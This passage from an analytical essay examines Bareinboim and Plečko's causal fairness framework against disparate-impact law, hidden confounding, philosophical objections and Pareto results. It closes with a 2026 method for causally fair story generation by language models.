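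*Inclusive Communities* concerned tax credits for low-income housing. A Texas non-profit argued that the state housing department awarded too many credits in minority areas. The Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but imposed a "robust causality requirement". Under this requirement, a racial imbalance alone does not make a prima facie case, which is the initial showing a plaintiff needs before the defendant has to justify its policy.

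This is consistent with Bareinboim's view that a gap is not enough. But the Court said plaintiffs could use statistical evidence to demonstrate the causal connection, and it did not require a causal diagram. It also did not adopt, in either case, the suggestion on the tutorial's closing slide that "no fairness claim can be made without solid causal underpinnings". Each ruling covers particular claims under a particular statute.

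The causal relation is also different. In *Inclusive Communities*, the plaintiff had to connect the defendant's policy to the disparity, whereas the Cookbook measures a pathway from race or gender to the outcome. The two coincide if South College sets its own admission rates, because equalising the rates across departments would remove the 14-point gap. If state law instead fixes the number of places in each department, the indirect effect is still 14 points and the Cookbook gives the same verdict, but the college did not cause the gap. According to one of the quotations on the tutorial's slide, such a case should be dismissed if the plaintiff cannot show causation, "for instance, because federal law substantially limits the Department's discretion".

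A structural causal model could represent the legal relation if the analyst replaced the decision rule and recomputed the disparity:

Effect of the policy = TV under the current policy − TV under an alternative policy

Bareinboim's tools therefore suit the legal question, but the Cookbook does not ask it.

When *Inclusive Communities* returned to the district court, the judge dismissed it because the non-profit had not proved that any policy caused the disparity, according to the Texas Attorney General's announcement. The non-profit also sued Dallas-area landlords who refused tenants with federal housing vouchers. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of that suit for lack of robust causation, according to Justia's *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019). If Black families are more likely to hold vouchers, then under the Cookbook's approach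 race would have an indirect effect on who gets housing, which would count as disparate impact unless business necessity excused it. The Fifth Circuit ended the case before the landlords had to justify their policy.

Other judges have required less proof. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), the Fourth Circuit accepted statistics showing that a landlord's demand for proof of legal immigration status fell disproportionately on Latino tenants. Courts may therefore differ on whether evidence of a pathway is enough.

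Legal scholars also disagree about the role of causation. D. James Greiner argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2008 that civil rights litigation should use explicit counterfactual methods instead of ordinary regression. Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejected the counterfactual model in 2019, partly because it treats race as something an analyst can change in isolation. In *Pleading for Housing Justice* (2025), Morris-Sammons objects to the courts' causality requirement, arguing that it has produced an analysis "devoid of history" in segregation cases. The Cookbook is more favourable to plaintiffs on this point. If past segregation affects where people live and a lender uses zip codes, the Cookbook counts the resulting disparity as evidence of disparate impact unless business necessity excuses it.

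Federal enforcement of disparate impact has shrunk since an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give it low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act remain in force because an executive order cannot repeal them, but enforcement now depends mainly on private plaintiffs and on states with their own laws. The doctrine also has critics on the Supreme Court, including Justice Clarence Thomas, who, as the Federalist Society notes, argued in his *Inclusive Communities* dissent that the Court had been wrong to read disparate-impact liability into Title VII. These developments weaken the practical case for testing indirect and spurious effects for federal compliance, but not the case for testing the direct effect, since disparate treatment remains illegal.

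## Does adding causal structure solve the problem?

Bareinboim argues that statistical criteria cannot show how a disparity arose, and the example of two colleges with the same gap supports this. He also argues that causal criteria can show how it arose. This second claim needs a separate defence, because causal criteria might fail too.

### The diagram comes from outside the data

The Standard Fairness Model allows a hidden factor to link the protected attribute and the confounders, such as whatever makes the men in the start-up's pool older. It rules out every other hidden link between its groups of variables, so in the admissions case it excludes the kind of hidden factors Kruskal suspected.

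If that assumption fails, even perfect records can lead to the wrong verdict. South College admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants, and 70% of men but only 50% of women apply to science. Suppose men and women are equally good at mathematics, but the top 70% of men by mathematical skill apply to science and only the top half of women do. Suppose also that the officers ignore the department and judge skill from the application, which the records omit. They admit 80% of applicants above a bar and 10% of those below it, but they set the bar lower for men, at the top 70% instead of the top half. South's records would be the same, but the whole 14-point gap would be direct discrimination, and the Fairness Cookbook would find none.

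Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the danger with two models that have a hidden common cause of mediator and outcome. The indirect effect is 28% in the first model and 4% in the second. They write that both models generate the same data, but with their printed coefficients, the outcome rate for group x0 is 33% in the first and 39% in the second. The South College example makes their point without that flaw.

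Plečko and Bareinboim do offer ways to relax the assumption. They show that their guarantee for a predictor trained under causal constraints still holds when hidden factors link the outcome to the other variables, because those factors can affect the prediction only through the variables the developer supplies. This helps with software whose inputs are known, but not with admissions officers who see more than the records contain.

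For other cases, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, call the assumptions a possible limitation and suggest calculating a range for each effect instead of a single figure. If the analyst allowed for hidden factors of this kind at South, any valid range for the direct effect would include both 0 and 14 points, so it would not settle a lawsuit.

Experts may also disagree about the diagram. In *Toward A Causal Framework for Modeling Perception* (2024), José Álvarez and Salvatore Ruggieri propose a theory of how two observers may draw different arrows, or draw the same arrows but disagree about how strong the effects are. The theory assumes that people have explicit causal models in mind, which Álvarez and Ruggieri concede may be unrealistic. In *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026), Álvarez applied the theory to German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants,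 with several experts judging the same cases. Changing the expert's causal model changed the fairness assessment and some of the decisions. Whether two experts counted as disagreeing depended on the distance measure and threshold Álvarez chose.

Plečko and Bareinboim could reply that many disagreements are harmless. They prove that arrows among the confounders or among the mediators do not change the effects the Cookbook estimates. Two experts can disagree about whether education affects family status or the reverse and still get the same answer, as long as both class the two variables as mediators. The dispute matters if one of them classes education as a confounder, as in the example of religion and hiring. Plečko and Bareinboim also argue that people need a formal language to state and examine such assumptions. A diagram at least gives the two experts something specific to argue about,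 although they cannot use it to determine who is right.

### Averages can hide discrimination

The start-up that favours younger men and older women shows a different weakness. Its 20-point advantage for men under 40 becomes an equal disadvantage for men over 40, so for any set of applicants, the average direct effect of being male is:

Direct effect = 0.2 × (1 − 2 × share over 40)

| Applicants | Share over 40 | Direct effect |
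|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 0 |
| Women | 41% | 0.036 |
| Applicants under 40 | 0% | 0.2 |
| Applicants over 40 | 100% | −0.2 |

An analyst who looked only at the first row would clear the company. All of these measures are admissible, so a non-zero value proves that direct discrimination exists, but a value of zero does not rule it out. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore add another property, power. One measure is more powerful than another if it can be zero only when the other is zero too. Under the Standard Fairness Model, the effects within age groups are more powerful than the effect among women, which is more powerful than the effect among everyone.

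They recommend using the most powerful measure available, but the data limit which measures an analyst can estimate. Effects within groups defined by confounders, such as age, are identifiable, meaning that the diagram and the data together determine their values. Effects on individuals, or within groups defined by mediators or outcomes, generally are not. If the start-up favoured men with PhDs and women without them, and gender influenced who got a PhD, the analyst generally could not determine the effect for each group without further assumptions.

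Measuring the effect in a narrower group can also help the defendant. In another of their examples, a company gives men a 10-point bonus unless the applicant has at least 20 years of education, so the direct effect is about 9 points overall. The company argues that it cares only about highly educated applicants, and that the effect among them is zero. Plečko and Bareinboim correctly describe the company's claim as accurate, but a court would still have to decide whether the disadvantage to women with less education matters.

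Demographic parity still fails as a test, because the start-up also satisfies it. However, simply comparing hiring rates for men and women within each age group would find the same 20-point differences as the causal measure. In this case, the causal model contributes by showing that age is a suitable variable to hold fixed.

### Can an analyst change only someone's sex?

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the counterfactual itself. A structural causal model is modular, meaning that an analyst can replace one equation without changing the others. A diagram with an arrow from sex to department therefore presupposes that sex is separate from its social consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. If a society expects women to study the arts, that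 expectation is part of what it means to be a woman there. Removing the expectation while keeping "sex" unchanged would then be a conceptual mistake that better data could not correct.

Plečko and Bareinboim respond to a related worry in a footnote. They write that nobody intends to literally set a person's protected attribute, but that the comparison has a well-defined meaning once the analyst has a structural causal model. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that a model with sex as a separate part describes the world correctly.

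A better reply is to change what the decision-maker perceives. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues note in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) that researchers have done this by changing the name on a job application or concealing an applicant's appearance. Bareinboim could interpret the direct effect this way, as the difference in how officers would treat the same application if they thought it came from a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could still answer that a name suggests other things besides sex or race, such as class.

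The reply is much weaker for the indirect effect. Changing the name on an application cannot show which department a woman would have chosen if she had grown up as a man. Someone who accepts the objection could still calculate the gap within departments and treat it as a useful description. But the reason for comparing people within departments would then be a moral judgement about which applicants count as alike, rather than a claim about what caused the gap.

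### Causally fair policies that everyone would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues take the counterfactuals as given and ask what happens when a college adopts rules based on them. In their hypothetical example, 100,000 people apply to a college with a limited number of places. Race affects educational opportunity, which affects both preparation and test scores, but the college sees only race and test score. Everyone with a say in admissions wants more graduates, and they differ only in how much they value admitting students from a disadvantaged racial group.

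The researchers then calculate the best policy that satisfies each of several causal criteria. One is a causal version of equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. Another is path-specific fairness, which requires that changing an applicant's race along a chosen pathway not affect the chance of admission. In every case, another policy produces both more graduates and more diversity.

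Their main theorem generalises this result. It requires that:

- the stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and on the ranking of applicants within each racial group;
- the value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so that no large block of applicants ties.

For almost every population that meets these conditions, any policy satisfying the causal version of equalized odds or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning there is a feasible alternative that every stakeholder strictly prefers. The theorem also covers a criterion that compares applicants whose outcomes would match each other's under either decision. It doesn't cover a causal version of predictive parity, but Nilforoshan and colleagues show that this criterion also fails in common cases, including their college example.

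An even odder consequence of path-specific fairness in the example is that the college has to hold a lottery. The rule must hold for every combination of race and test score. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 60% chance. The rule requires this chance to be the same if the applicant's race were different. But race affects scores unpredictably, so with a different race the applicant might have had any score. The 60% must therefore equal the average chance of admission across all scores in the other group. Since nobody's chance exceeds 60%, everybody in that group must have exactly 60%, and the same reasoning then applies to the first group.

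Stakeholders would reject the lottery because another policy could produce both more diversity and more graduates. If the lottery admits a quarter of each group, the college could instead admit the highest-scoring quarter of each group. Diversity would stay the same and more students would graduate. Moving a few places to the disadvantaged group would then raise diversity and keep most of the extra graduates.

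The lottery result would not hold if a change of race always shifted scores by the same fixed amount, because the college could then use separate cut-offs that differed by that amount. The result also does not apply to Zhang and Bareinboim's version of the criterion, which requires fairness on average within broader groups, but Nilforoshan and colleagues say that policies satisfying this version are still typically dominated.

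Plečko and Bareinboim reached a similar conclusion in their geometric argument, which showed that a linear predictor with no direct, indirect or spurious effect could use no information about the applicant. They could still make three replies to Nilforoshan and colleagues. First, the theorem is about choosing a policy, so it does not affect the use of causal measures to explain an existing gap. Second, an institution can excuse a pathway as a business necessity, which makes the rule less severe. Third, the theorem covers only stakeholders who care solely about who gets in and who graduates, which excludes anyone who thinks it wrong in itself to treat applicants differently by race. That omission matters because the efficient policies generally set separate score cut-offs for each race, and the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard in 2023.

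Nilforoshan and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary equalized odds, a statistical criterion, so the result doesn't favor statistical criteria over causal ones. They want designers to choose policies by their expected consequences, and they point out that predicting consequences also takes causal reasoning.

### Do causal criteria reduce to statistical ones?

If a causal criterion were equivalent to demographic parity, the causal model would be unnecessary. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that the prediction for a person stay the same if their protected attribute were different. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2023), Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argued that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. They argued that any counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity, and that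 a developer can easily modify a predictor that satisfies demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair.

The argument has some force when nothing links the protected attribute to the background factors. Those factors are then distributed the same way in both groups, so a predictor that ignores the attribute and all its effects will treat the groups alike on average. Ricardo Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that the equivalence does not hold.

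Two earlier examples support Silva's argument. The start-up satisfies demographic parity, even though changing any applicant's gender would change that applicant's chance of an offer. In the version of the religion example where education affects religion, the company's rule is counterfactually fair because religion has no effect on hiring. The hiring rates still differ by 14 points.

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023), Jacy Reese Anthis and Victor Veitch showed when counterfactual fairness, a causal criterion, is equivalent to a statistical one. Under their assumptions, it is equivalent to demographic parity when the problem is measurement error. It is equivalent to equalized odds when people's outcomes affect whether they appear in the data, and to calibration (predictive parity as defined here) when their other characteristics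 affect whether they appear. An auditor in one of these situations can test counterfactual fairness with a simple statistic. But the auditor needs to know the causal structure to pick the right statistic, which supports Bareinboim's position. Counterfactual fairness also restricts direct and indirect effects together, so testing it this way does not distinguish between them.

### What removing each pathway costs

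Plečko and Bareinboim measured how much accuracy a predictor loses when a developer removes a pathway. The figures here come from the May 2024 preprint of their AAAI 2025 paper. If S is the set of pathways already removed and S′ is the same set with one more, the cost is the increase in average prediction error:

Excess loss = E[L(Ŷ with S′ removed, Y)] − E[L(Ŷ with S removed, Y)]

L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The increase in L from removing a pathway can depend on which others the developer has already removed, so the increase is averaged over all six possible orders of removal. This average is a Shapley value, used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors.

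On the COMPAS data, accuracy was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy by about 12% and narrowed the racial gap by 5 points. Removing the spurious effect reduced accuracy by 6% and narrowed the gap by 3 points, slightly more relative to the accuracy lost. Removing the direct effect reduced accuracy by almost nothing. The large loss from removing the indirect effect is unsurprising, because its mediators are prior offences, juvenile offences and the degree of the charge. On the census salary data, removing the indirect effect again reduced accuracy the most, but removing the direct effect narrowed the gender gap the most relative to the accuracy lost.

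Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension from a causal point of view, and say this refutes researchers who found no trade-off. Their conclusion holds if accuracy means matching the recorded outcomes. But Anthis and Veitch show that, under plausible conditions, a counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one for an unbiased population. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a predictor can get better at predicting the conduct while matching arrest records less accurately.

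### From a fair score to a fair decision

In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that causal criteria share a difficulty with statistical ones. A score may satisfy the criterion, but the decisions based on it may not. The cut-off that widened a 2-point hiring gap to 100 points can also undo a direct effect of zero. Suppose half the applicants are under 40, and a company scores them as follows:

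| | Men | Women | Direct effect on score | Direct effect on hiring, cut-off 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 55 | 45 | 10 | 100 |
| Over 40 | 25 | 35 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 0 | 50 |

The average direct effect on the score is zero, yet the company hires every young man and nobody else.

Plečko and Bareinboim respond by splitting each effect on the decision into a part from the score and a part from the cut-off. They define the margin complement as the decision, counted as 0 or 1, minus the score. The direct effect on the decision is then the direct effect on the score plus the direct effect on the margin complement, here 0 + 50 points. The indirect and spurious effects split the same way. An auditor can therefore see how much of the disparity along each pathway the cut-off introduced, but must audit the decisions as well as the scores to do so.

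### Stories written by language models

In October 2026, Patrik Okanović, Torsten Hoefler and Plečko extended the approach to text in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, a paper Bareinboim did not co-write. In their example, an analyst asks a language model for stories about fictional job applicants, including each person's education, employment and salary. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep differences that come from education.

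The method works in five steps:

1. Software identifies the variables in the request.
2. It estimates how they are related in real population data.
3. It takes a causal diagram from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove, and the software adjusts the population data accordingly.
5. The software draws a set of characteristics from the adjusted data and tells the language model to write a story that includes them.

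Okanović and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 31 billion parameters, on three US surveys and one synthetic population. When they removed all three effects, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed differences due to education, a salary gap remained, as intended.

The results are similar across models partly because the software chooses each character's education and salary before the language model writes anything. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the model repeats those details faithfully. It does not show that the model has become less biased in other respects, and Okanović and colleagues warn that the stories may still contain stereotypes. The method also needs representative population data and a credible diagram. The researchers say that experts may have to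 correct a diagram proposed by a language model.
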